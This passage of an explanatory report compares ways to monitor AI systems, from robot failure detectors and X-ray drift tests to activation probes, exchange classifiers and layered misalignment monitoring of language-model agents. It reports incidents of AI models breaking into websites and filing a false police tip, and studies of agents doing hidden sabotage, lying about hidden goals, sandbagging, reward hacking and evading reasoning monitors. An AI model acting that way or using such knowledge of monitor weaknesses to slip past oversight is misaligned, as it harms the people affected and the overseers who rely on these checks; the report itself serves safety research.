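A more general reason not to use this record to rank the monitors is that people usually learn of an incident because something bad happened or somebody went looking. If an input monitor stops a request before the system acts, there is no incident to report.

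Suppose the retailer uses only its input monitor, and clerks check every alarm correctly. The monitor catches 70% of the mistakes the agent would make, which is seven of the ten each day, or 2,555 a year. The other 1,095 become wrong refunds and enter the retailer's incident log. Someone who read only that log might conclude that the monitor was useless, because every failure in it is one the monitor missed.

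The police tip is a small real example of the same effect. The tip was an input to the police, and treating it as spam kept it from investigators. ABC News notes that officials didn't explain why it went to spam, so this may have been luck. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them. If Anthropic hadn't, the only trace of the blocked tip would have been a message in a spam folder.

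Some prevented or interrupted attacks do become public. Anthropic told CyberScoop that it discovered a Chinese hacking operation by using classifiers to look for suspicious activity and then having investigators examine the prompts. A single request to scan a system for weaknesses can come from an attacker or from someone paid to protect that system, so the investigators looked at many prompts and answers together. Monitoring inputs succeeded here, though the discovery also relied on outputs.

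The selection effect also applies to consequence monitors. If the ledger check stops a wrong payment, the retailer loses nothing, and an outside researcher will never hear of it. The record is also likely to omit harm that is slow or hard to measure, so it consists mostly of visible harm that somebody chose to disclose. Bot Mutiny cites another case, in which Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May 2026. Google disclosed it only after a newspaper approached the company.

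One disclosure can also lead to others. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found its first three incidents the next day. The earliest had happened in April. The cluster of reports that summer therefore reflects when companies looked as well as when their models misbehaved.

Searching all the records, whether or not anyone has complained, is a better way to find what happened. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. But searching for internet access is much less informative when a test's task is to visit live web pages, as in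 the test that produced the police tip, than when a test should have no access.

A search of past incidents still can't show how many failures a monitor prevented. To find out, the retailer has to record every request it blocks, have auditors decide what the correct answer would have been, and audit a random sample of the requests it allows. The input monitor raises about 57 alarms a day, so auditing one in ten would take about six audits a day. Over a month, the auditors would expect to find about 21 real mistakes among the blocked requests, enough for a rough estimate of how many failures never reached the incident log.

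## What happens when both kinds are tested on robots and medical systems?

Auditing the requests a monitor blocked shows how many failures it prevented, but not how a different monitor would have handled the same requests. Robot researchers can compare monitors by recording many runs, applying several monitors to each recording, and checking the alarms against what the robot went on to do.

### Two detectors on the same robot

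Many robots are controlled by models that learn to imitate movements people have demonstrated. A typical model plans 16 movements, carries out the first eight and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap by eight movements. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap in Sentinel, a monitoring system with two detectors.

The consistency detector checks whether consecutive plans agree. If one plan takes the robot past an obstacle on the left, the next should normally do the same. The model can produce different plans for the same situation, so the detector samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between consecutive sets. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold that 95% of successful runs stay below.

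The progress detector is a consequence monitor. It uses a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, to judge whether the robot is failing, based on a video of the run so far, the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The consistency detector is closer to an internal-state monitor, because it measures how consistent the robot's plans are rather than whether they will do harm.

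Sentinel raises an alarm when either detector does. The alarm times in the table are measured from the start of the task. For the simulated tasks, they cover only runs with altered objects or positions.

| Task and type of failure | Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic movements | Consistency | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| | Progress | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
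| | Both | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |
| Closing a box, mostly steady but wrong | Consistency | 65% | 3% | 9.1 s |
| | Progress | 88% | 11% | 22.0 s |
| | Both | 96% | 14% | 12.2 s |
| Covering an object, steady but wrong | Consistency | 12% | 7% | 7.7 s |
| | Progress | 85% | 7% | 12.0 s |
| | Both | 88% | 11% | 8.7 s |
| Pushing a real chair | Consistency | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| | Progress | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
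| | Both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The consistency detector caught nearly every erratic failure but missed most runs where the robot consistently put the cover in the wrong place. The refund agent's outdated returns policy is a similar fault, since the agent applies it consistently. Using both detectors caught more failures in every test but usually raised more false alarms. The chair test had only 20 runs, so one false alarm accounts for the whole 10%.

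The progress detector's alarms left little time to act. In the box tests, they came after 21 or 22 seconds, while a cruder version that flagged a failure when time ran out did so at about 23. These times exclude the wait for the model's response, which averaged 14 seconds for GPT-4o, the model used in the box and chair tests. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because steady failures are usually less urgent than erratic ones. Newer models may well respond faster and more accurately.

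The tests also included input monitors, which compared camera images with images from successful runs. With boxes of the usual size, these monitors raised false alarms on 5% of successful runs. The robot closed 41% of the altered boxes correctly, and the monitors raised a false alarm on every one of those successful runs.

### When the input shows the consequences

Input monitors did much better in Xu, Nguyen and colleagues' *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). Their method, FAIL-Detect, learns what successful runs look like and sets a separate threshold for each moment of the task. Its most reliable score uses only the camera images and the robot's own position. In 16 comparisons of accuracy on simulated tasks, this score came first at least nine times and Sentinel's consistency detector came first four times. The consistency detector usually raised its alarm after an average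 successful run would have finished. Xu and colleagues left out Sentinel's progress detector, so they didn't compare input monitors with consequence monitors.

Many of FAIL-Detect's alarms came just as the robot dropped something. A robot's next camera image shows the result of its last movement, so a monitor that reads inputs can detect consequences too. A monitor that reads the refund agent's inputs can't do this, because a new customer's message contains no evidence about whether the previous refund was right.

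FAIL-Detect had the same weakness as other input monitors when conditions changed. When real robots folded towels and wiped up spills under new conditions, it sometimes raised alarms on nearly every successful run because its thresholds had been set under normal conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these runs were slow or jerky enough to justify an alarm. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) proposes a different remedy, in which a vision-language model examines each anomaly and discards the harmless ones.

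*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when both a robot's observations are unusual and the robot is very uncertain about what to do next. The monitor caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs. When either sign was enough, with thresholds set the same way, it caught every failure and raised false alarms on 95% of successful runs.

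A team that has recordings of failures can train a probe instead. *SAFE* (2025) presents a probe that reads the last layer of a general-purpose robot model, and tests it on tasks left out of the probe's training. In simulation, its average AUROC was 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance, applied to the same activations, fell from 0.80 to 0.67. This suggests that a probe trained on known failures can learn something general about failing, beyond what is unusual for one task.

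### Alarms that cost more than they save

These figures don't show whether acting on an alarm helps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *RESCUE*, using a simulator that can return a robot to an earlier moment and try a different response. They examined 66 failed runs of one robot model, all of which ended when time ran out at step 220. If the robot carried on, only 14 runs had a point with at least an even chance of success, and the last such point typically came at step 44. If the robot instead put down what it was holding and backed away before trying again, 33 runs had such a point, and the last one typically came at step 64.

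A simple progress monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time, caught 88% of the failures, but its average alarm came at step 133. By then, the main benefit of stopping was saving the remaining 87 steps.

The calculation assumes that resetting the robot is as burdensome as ten typical successful runs. In 100 runs, about 14 fail and the monitor catches 12. Stopping those 12 early saves the equivalent of about 1.1 resets. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot also has to start the task again. The savings therefore offset less than one false alarm among the 86 successful runs, a rate of about 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, or about six false alarms, so the robot would have done better without it.

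A probe modelled on SAFE did worse. Its threshold was supposed to allow 5% false alarms, but the actual rate was 26.5% on tasks that were new to it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less. When the researchers added random errors to a robot's movements so that more runs failed, the probe did reduce costs in three of six tests.

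The result for the progress monitor held when a reset took only twice as long as a successful run. However, the calculation includes only time, and early alarms would matter far more if a failing robot could injure someone.

The same experiments exposed a flaw in how researchers often test robot monitors. Failed runs lasted the full 220 steps and successful ones ended sooner, so a score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked only at the early part of each run, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64. Römer and colleagues similarly found that scores that accumulate during a run, as Sentinel's consistency score does, can detect failures largely because failed runs are longer.

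Measuring a monitor's delay from the start of the failure gives a better estimate. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does this for monitors that read a robot model's activations. A monitor that read all the activations was faster on two sets of tasks, but 29 to 38% of its alarms came before the failure began. These early alarms could be correct predictions, or false alarms in runs that happened to fail later.

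### Traffic predictions that are wrong but harmless

A self-driving car's software predicts where other road users will go and plans around them. Suppose it predicts that another car will stay in its lane. The error is dangerous if that car turns into the self-driving car's lane, but if it turns away, the prediction is just as wrong and the road is clearer.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Farid, Veer and colleagues, presents a detector that distinguishes these cases. The planning software gives each possible future a penalty, which rises when other vehicles come too close, for example. The detector computes the penalties for many predicted futures and for what actually happened, and raises an alarm if the actual penalty is higher than nearly all the predicted ones. A prediction error that changes the best plan triggers an alarm only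 if the situation also turns out worse than predicted.

The researchers labelled 2,568 short stretches of driving by hand and found harmful prediction errors in 3.5% of them. The table gives each method's results at the threshold that worked best on these data. The last column uses thresholds chosen beforehand and comes from separate recordings of human drivers, which contain no collisions.

| What triggers the alarm | False alarms | Harmful errors missed | Safe human driving flagged |
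|---|---|---|---|
| The other vehicle's movement was improbable | 45.9% | 24.5% | 58.5% |
| A collision is close if nobody changes course | 17.3% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| A hostile driver could cause a collision | 23.7% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| The cost was higher than predicted | 8.4% | 7.9% | 5.4–6.4% |

With so few harmful errors, about 6% of the alarms for improbable movements would be correct, compared with 28% of the cost-based alarms. The check for a hostile driver, which works like a very cautious safety filter, missed slightly fewer harmful errors than the cost-based detector but raised almost three times as many false alarms.

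The cost-based detector still depends on a good definition of harm. Farid and colleagues also set it to miss at most 5% of cases in which the actual cost was within the highest 5% of predicted costs. It missed 13.9% of the errors that people had labelled harmful, because their labels didn't match the cost-based definition.

### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

A robot run succeeds or fails within minutes, but a hospital may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. A classifier checked each image for 14 findings. The researchers compared samples of images from different months with a drift test that used both the images and the classifier's outputs.

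The drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed. If the hospital only wanted to know whether the classifier could still recognise those findings, the drift test raised a false alarm. But the classifier had no label for COVID-19, so its AUROC couldn't show that patients now had the disease.

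The accuracy figure had other weaknesses. Software extracted the "true" findings from the radiologists' reports, and drift can affect that software too. Averages can also hide changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some findings changed more.

A drift alarm can also show that an audit has become misleading. Suppose the retailer always audits 90 single-item orders and ten multi-item orders. After the sales promotion, multi-item orders make up 30% of requests and the real error rate is 2%, but this audit would still estimate it at 1%. By monitoring the inputs, the auditors would see that the mix of orders had changed and that they needed to change their sample.

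The drift test needed many images. With 500 in each sample, it failed to detect even large simulated increases in the share of male patients. With 4,000, it detected the change once extra male patients made up 40% of the new sample. A small clinic could take months to collect that many X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between groups, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65 to do the same.

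Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed more directly that changes that don't matter can set off a drift alarm. They took two public chest X-ray classifiers and altered their activations only in ways that the final layer ignores, so every prediction stayed the same. A monitor on the activations raised an alarm in all six tests, and one on the outputs raised none.

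The researchers then applied 30 simulated changes, such as blur and lower contrast, to the images. The activation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The best predictor of harm depended on how harm was defined. A shift in the average predicted probability best predicted whether the probabilities had become less accurate, while a measure of change in the activations best predicted whether the classifier had become worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. Neither classifier was in clinical use, and both performed below the standard the researchers had set in advance, so the study is mainly evidence about how to test monitors.

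### When a warning changes the outcome

Even complete and accurate outcome data can mislead if the model's warnings lead to treatment, as with the sepsis warnings described earlier. Suppose a model warns about 150 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 75 of those 150 would deteriorate, as would 25 of the other 850. Suppose also that treating all 150 prevents 60% of their deteriorations.

| | No treatment | Treatment after a warning |
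|---|---|---|
| Patients with a warning who deteriorate | 75 | 30 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 25 | 25 |
| Apparent detection rate | 75% | 55% |
| Warnings that appear correct | 50% | 20% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but its measured performance is much worse when the treatment works. A monitor that tracked this performance would raise an alarm just as the system began to save patients. If the staff grew tired of the model's warnings and stopped responding, the figures would return to those in the first column. The model would then seem to have improved, although 45 more patients would have deteriorated.

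The total number of patients who deteriorate is less misleading here, because it falls from 100 to 55 when the treatment works. But it depends on how ill the patients are on arrival, so a hospital must adjust for that. The hospital can also test the model before staff see its warnings, although the results become less relevant as patients and treatments change.

Stopping a robot also prevents researchers from seeing what would have happened if it had kept going. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could find out by restoring the simulator and letting the run continue, but a hospital can't do that with a patient.

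### What carries over between the two fields

Altering the boxes and altering the activations are very different tests, but both produced alarms about harmless changes, which is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one kind of data. In both fields, the definition of harm also matters as much as how the monitor works. The cost-based traffic detector and the X-ray classifiers each gave different results when the researchers changed that definition.

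Whether unusual inputs predict failure depends on the task. In another of Agia and colleagues' simulations, a robot pushed a T-shaped block into position. The same kind of input monitor that had failed on the altered boxes performed well on this task, because unusual positions tended to precede failure. A team therefore has to test an input monitor on unusual cases that the system handles correctly, as well as on failures.

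An early signal is more useful when the outcome takes longer to learn. An input monitor for the box-closing robot is at most seconds faster than watching whether the box closes. In a hospital, it may be weeks faster than waiting for the outcome, so even an alarm that is often false can be useful if responding takes little time or money. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay experts to label new images and test the model again.

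## How well does each kind work on language models and AI agents?

A company that runs a language model can record the prompt, the activations, the written reasoning, the answer and every tool call as they happen. Researchers have tested monitors at each of these points, the earliest of which is the prompt.

### High-stakes prompts

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise prompts where the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes find the conversations where a mistake would matter most, but another monitor has to find the mistake itself, since the model may answer a high-stakes question, such as one about chest pain, correctly.

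The probes read one middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained them on prompts written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as medium-sized language models that read the same text.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes prompts and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half the test prompts were high-stakes, a far larger share than most services would see. If only 100 prompts in 10,000 were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so 30% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 36% for the language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes, and most of the language models, are not good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects the user.

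The probe's main advantage is that it needs only about a millionth of the computation a language model does, so a team can run it on every prompt and use a language model only when the probe is unsure. The researchers ranked the prompts by probe score, sent those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. When an eight-billion-parameter monitor checked 40% of the prompts and the probe handled the rest, the combination did as well as the monitor did alone on all of them. Combining the probe with the strongest monitor saved computation but didn't improve on that monitor's best result.

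Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It also gave a request for advice on harassing people a lower score when that request followed one for a holiday itinerary. The researchers wrote these examples to find weaknesses, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

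GPT-4o also labelled the test prompts, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its results. The retailer could collect that many from its own requests in a day.

### One dangerous request in a very long prompt

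In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's probes to try to detect something closer to harm, namely requests for help with cyberattacks. They call this input monitoring because the probes classify the user's request, but they do so using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Training the probes on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones, so the researchers mostly trained on short prompts and tested whether the probes still worked on long ones. The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them computer code.

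The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose it raises an alarm when the average is above zero, and that the tokens in a 100-token request for an attack average 4 while those in ordinary code average −1. The request triggers an alarm on its own, but in the middle of 900,000 tokens of code it raises the average only from −1 to about −0.999, which is too low to trigger one.

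Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but it gives longer prompts more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each separate ten-token passage has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 9% for one of 900,000.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and then takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with three other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompts as text.

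| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | False alarms on short, harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 17.5% |
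| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

Testing only short prompts would have shown little difference between these monitors. On long prompts, the simple average missed almost everything it should have caught, and the probe that used the highest-scoring tokens would have blocked nearly half of ordinary work. The selected probe avoided both failures even though its training included no long prompts. It was still weak on attacks that develop over several conversation turns, missing about twice as many as Gemini did.

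The miss rates also depend on where the researchers set the thresholds. Because attacks are so rare, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A company more worried about attacks could choose a lower threshold.

Like McKenzie and colleagues, they combined the probe with a language model. Prompts with a low probe score pass, those with a high score count as attacks, and the language model classifies the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone. Another setting had a lower error than running Flash on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges for the errors overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Newer models would probably classify prompts better than Gemini 2.5. Google has since used these findings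 to put probes into its Gemini products.

### Judging an answer together with its question

A prompt shows what the user wants but not how the model will respond. The model may refuse a dangerous request, or give dangerous details in reply to a vague one. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, therefore combined an input classifier, which read the prompt, with an output classifier, which read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it called a constitution.

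In automated tests with 10,000 prompts designed to extract forbidden information, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In ordinary use, the model refused an extra 0.38% of requests, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

This design's weakness was that the output classifier judged the answer without the conversation that led to it. "Yes, stir in the second one slowly" is harmless advice about cake batter but not about explosives. The retailer's ledger check avoids a similar problem by comparing each refund with the goods that came back, since a refund of 100 pounds doesn't look wrong by itself.

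Anthropic's successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), uses an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer in the context of the whole conversation. Running a large exchange classifier on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a monitor that needs less compute screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. Anthropic also trained probes on the model's activations and combined their scores with the classifier's.

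The complete system refused 0.05% of production traffic. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that would be about 500 needless refusals, compared with about 3,800 extra refusals under the 2025 system. It used a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier would have needed on its own. This isn't directly comparable with the 23.7% figure, which is the computation used by the earlier classifiers relative to that used by the model they protected.

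In the refund agent example's terms, the exchange classifier is a consequence monitor that also reads the input. It checks whether the answer is harmful, using the facts it needs from the prompt.

### What written reasoning adds

*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) tested how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor. In one type of test, the model answers the same question twice, once with a hint in the prompt and once without. If the hint changes the answer, the monitor should be able to tell from the run with the hint. The answer alone is weak evidence, because the model might have given it without the hint. The reasoning may mention the hint or show the model reaching the answer another way.

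Monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning also generally made a model easier to monitor. This fits the earlier experiment with misleading hints. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that some recent models are better than their predecessors at evading monitors of their reasoning.

Monitoring a model's reasoning is also useful only when the model reasons in writing before it answers. If it answers immediately, its activations are the only thing to monitor between the prompt and the answer.

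### Does a monitor need the original activations?

The usual argument for activation monitors is that a model's internal state contains evidence missing from the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by giving monitors activations from slightly different versions of the same conversation.

Their monitor is more flexible than an ordinary probe. It is a small set of extra weights that switch on after the conversation ends. With these weights on, the model answers a yes-or-no question about what it has just done, using its internal record of the conversation. To test the monitor, the researchers either added a random vector to the model's activations or subtracted it. The trained monitor correctly identified which they had done, even though nothing in the text revealed it.

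The main test used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. A hint in the prompt favoured one verdict, and the monitor had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without it. The model gave its verdict in a single token, with no written reasoning.

One monitor learned from the original conversations. The others learned from altered copies, which the same model had processed again, but they still had to predict what happened in the original conversations. The last row of the table shows a much simpler method, which uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative. All figures are AUROCs.

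| What the monitor used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The same text packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The same text after an added system instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| A paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| The strength of the model's preference | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

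The original activations always gave the best average result, but they never beat the best altered version by more than 0.014. The same pattern held in a second task, where the monitor had to judge whether an instruction hidden in contributor notes had led an agent to accept a change to a program.

All the methods did worse on posts where a paraphrase changed the verdict the model would have given without the hint, but the original activations often had a larger advantage on these posts. The simple preference score became much less reliable, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other posts.

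Original activations also helped monitors predict, from a conversation without any hint, whether a particular hint would have changed the answer. This prediction comes earlier in the chain, so an internal-state monitor can give some warning that a model is easily swayed before anyone tries to sway it.

The main result means that a company that keeps only the text of its conversations can run the same model over that text later and recover nearly all the evidence, provided it keeps the exact words. But paying to run the model again removes much of a probe's cost advantage, and the result comes too late to stop the original answer. The experiment covers only one-token answers from fairly small models. Original activations might matter more, or less, in a task that takes an agent hundreds of steps.

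### Catching sabotage step by step

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) directly compared monitoring agents' activations with monitoring their text. The study gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden side task that the user had not requested. The monitors had to recognise the steps the agent took after it began the side task.

The researchers trained the probes mainly to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, and did not train them on sabotage of this kind. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained such a falsehood. In most cases, the falsehood contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so anyone could determine the correct label by reading the text.

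The researchers turned a lie-detecting probe into an action monitor by adding a question after every tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The model then processed the answers "Yes" and "No" separately, and the monitor's score was the difference between the probe's readings for the two. If the agent has been working on a hidden task, "No" should look much more like a lie than "Yes".

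The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions and the results, but not its reasoning or the instructions that set up the side task. The tests covered 700 runs in SHADE-Arena and 3,140 in BashArena, two collections of simulated agent tasks.

| Test | Best probes, AUROC | Strongest text monitors, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

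These differences are small, but the gap was much wider at a threshold an alarm might use. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. For each of the three largest agents, the best probe also caught more sabotage steps than the agent did when it monitored its own transcript.

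The test favoured the probes in one respect, because the text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI had found valuable. Some commercial models might also have done better as monitors if their providers had not blocked many requests. The results therefore show that probes can beat monitors that see only actions, but not that they beat every text monitor.

The researchers also set the 1% threshold on the same harmless steps they used for the test. A threshold chosen in advance might have produced more false alarms, as Gao found with other agent tasks. Even a true rate of 1% per step could be too high, because false alarms add up over a long task. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

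However, the measure was the share of sabotage steps flagged, and one alarm may be enough to stop a run. A monitor that flags half the steps could still catch most sabotaging agents. The monitor's value then depends on how much damage the agent does before the first alarm. If the probe scores a tool call after it has run, the alarm can prevent only later steps.

### When the text can't settle the question

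Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on lies that no text monitor could detect from the conversation alone. They used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. Two versions might deny the same goal in the same way even when only one was lying.

The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others. The weakest result came from a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. The researchers suspect that this model didn't "believe" it had the goal when asked. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

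A simpler method detected lies about as well as one of the best kinds of specially trained probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. It asked the model about the lie and compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying it. The model therefore contained evidence of the lie that could sometimes be found without training a probe.

This seems to conflict with the small advantage that Oldfield and colleagues measured. One likely explanation is that all their altered conversations went through the same model, which would keep any hidden goal it had. If so, a monitor gains a lot from access to the right model and only a little from the activations of the original run. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

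A probe that detects knowing falsehoods also can't catch honest mistakes. Suppose the refund agent approves a return under last year's policy, believing it is still current. If someone asks whether it followed the policy and it says yes, the probe has no lie to detect. The ledger check would miss the error too, since the amount matches the returned goods, but an auditor with the current policy would catch it.

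Probes can look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and probes that detect it during a run. An internal-state monitor is an obvious choice here because you can't detect a successful cheat from the score alone.

### Evidence from actions and their effects

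Tool calls give a monitor something more definite to judge than a written answer does. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, described earlier, rarely blocked harmless actions in ordinary work but missed some actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Often the difficulty was working out from the earlier conversation what the user had authorised. Like the exchange classifier, this monitor worked near the end of the chain but needed information from the beginning.

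There is less evidence on monitoring where an agent's actions eventually lead. Most of it comes from the simulations discussed earlier, including those of Pandya and colleagues, in which someone had defined failure in advance. Real conversations rarely come with such a definition, but they often contain a person's reaction.

OpenAI has described a way to use users' reactions to find failures that nobody anticipated. A reasoning model reads a conversation and looks for signs that the answer didn't help the user, then tries to work out what went wrong. OpenAI reports that reasoning models can do this even when users haven't noticed a problem.

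If one of the retailer's customers gave up because the agent kept asking for documents, a model that read the conversation could flag it the same day and identify the cause. That would be too late to help with the customer's first attempt, but the retailer could still call the customer back and correct the agent's instructions.

Users' reactions can also mislead. People who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o were reacting favourably to a fault. A model that looks for subtle signs of harm might do better than a count of thumbs-up ratings, but it would still need a standard for what is good for the user, separate from what the user enjoys.

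### What OpenAI monitors in practice

OpenAI combines several of these methods to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system, which has four layers followed by a human response.

| Layer | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A reviewer based on a language model |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
| 3 | Automated investigation |

The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident becomes serious, so it starts with the agent's internal state and moves towards a fuller investigation of what the agent has done. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as agents that its staff use. Monitoring training runs matters because an agent can cause real damage before it is released, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

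OpenAI checks the system against simulated attacks and recorded incidents. The recorded incidents show whether the monitors would catch a known failure if it happened again. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to include in a test.

OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The monitoring covers all external use in which the model has tools, which OpenAI says requires significant computing power. Text-only conversations can also cause harm, but an agent with tools can act before anyone has read its answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several protections, along with training the model to behave well, isolating it during research, and using safeguards that block actions.

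OpenAI also uses monitors to compare models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably behaves better, but the monitor may instead have missed more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI reports other tests in which Astra was better at respecting security limits, which supports the first explanation. Auditing a random sample of unflagged tasks would give more direct evidence.

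OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one source of evidence, alongside fixed tests and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests have known right answers but cover only risks someone has foreseen. Monitoring covers what the model does in real work, but the right answer there is often unknown until someone investigates.

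## How should the two kinds be combined?

OpenAI's layers pass suspicious cases from one monitor to the next. A team could also act when any monitor flags a case, or only when several do. The choice matters for the refund agent, whose input monitor catches 70% of mistakes and flags 5% of correct decisions, while its ledger check catches 80% and flags 2%.

### Three rules for two monitors

If the input monitor and the ledger check err independently, the ledger check is equally likely to miss a mistake whether or not the input monitor caught it. A false alarm from one also doesn't change the chance of a false alarm from the other.

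If the retailer holds a refund when *either* monitor raises an alarm, a mistake gets through only when both miss it. That happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time, so the detection rate is 94%. But a correct refund has to pass both monitors, which happens 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 6.9%. Sentinel, the robot monitor, used this rule.

If *both* monitors have to raise an alarm, the detection rate is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% and the false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%.

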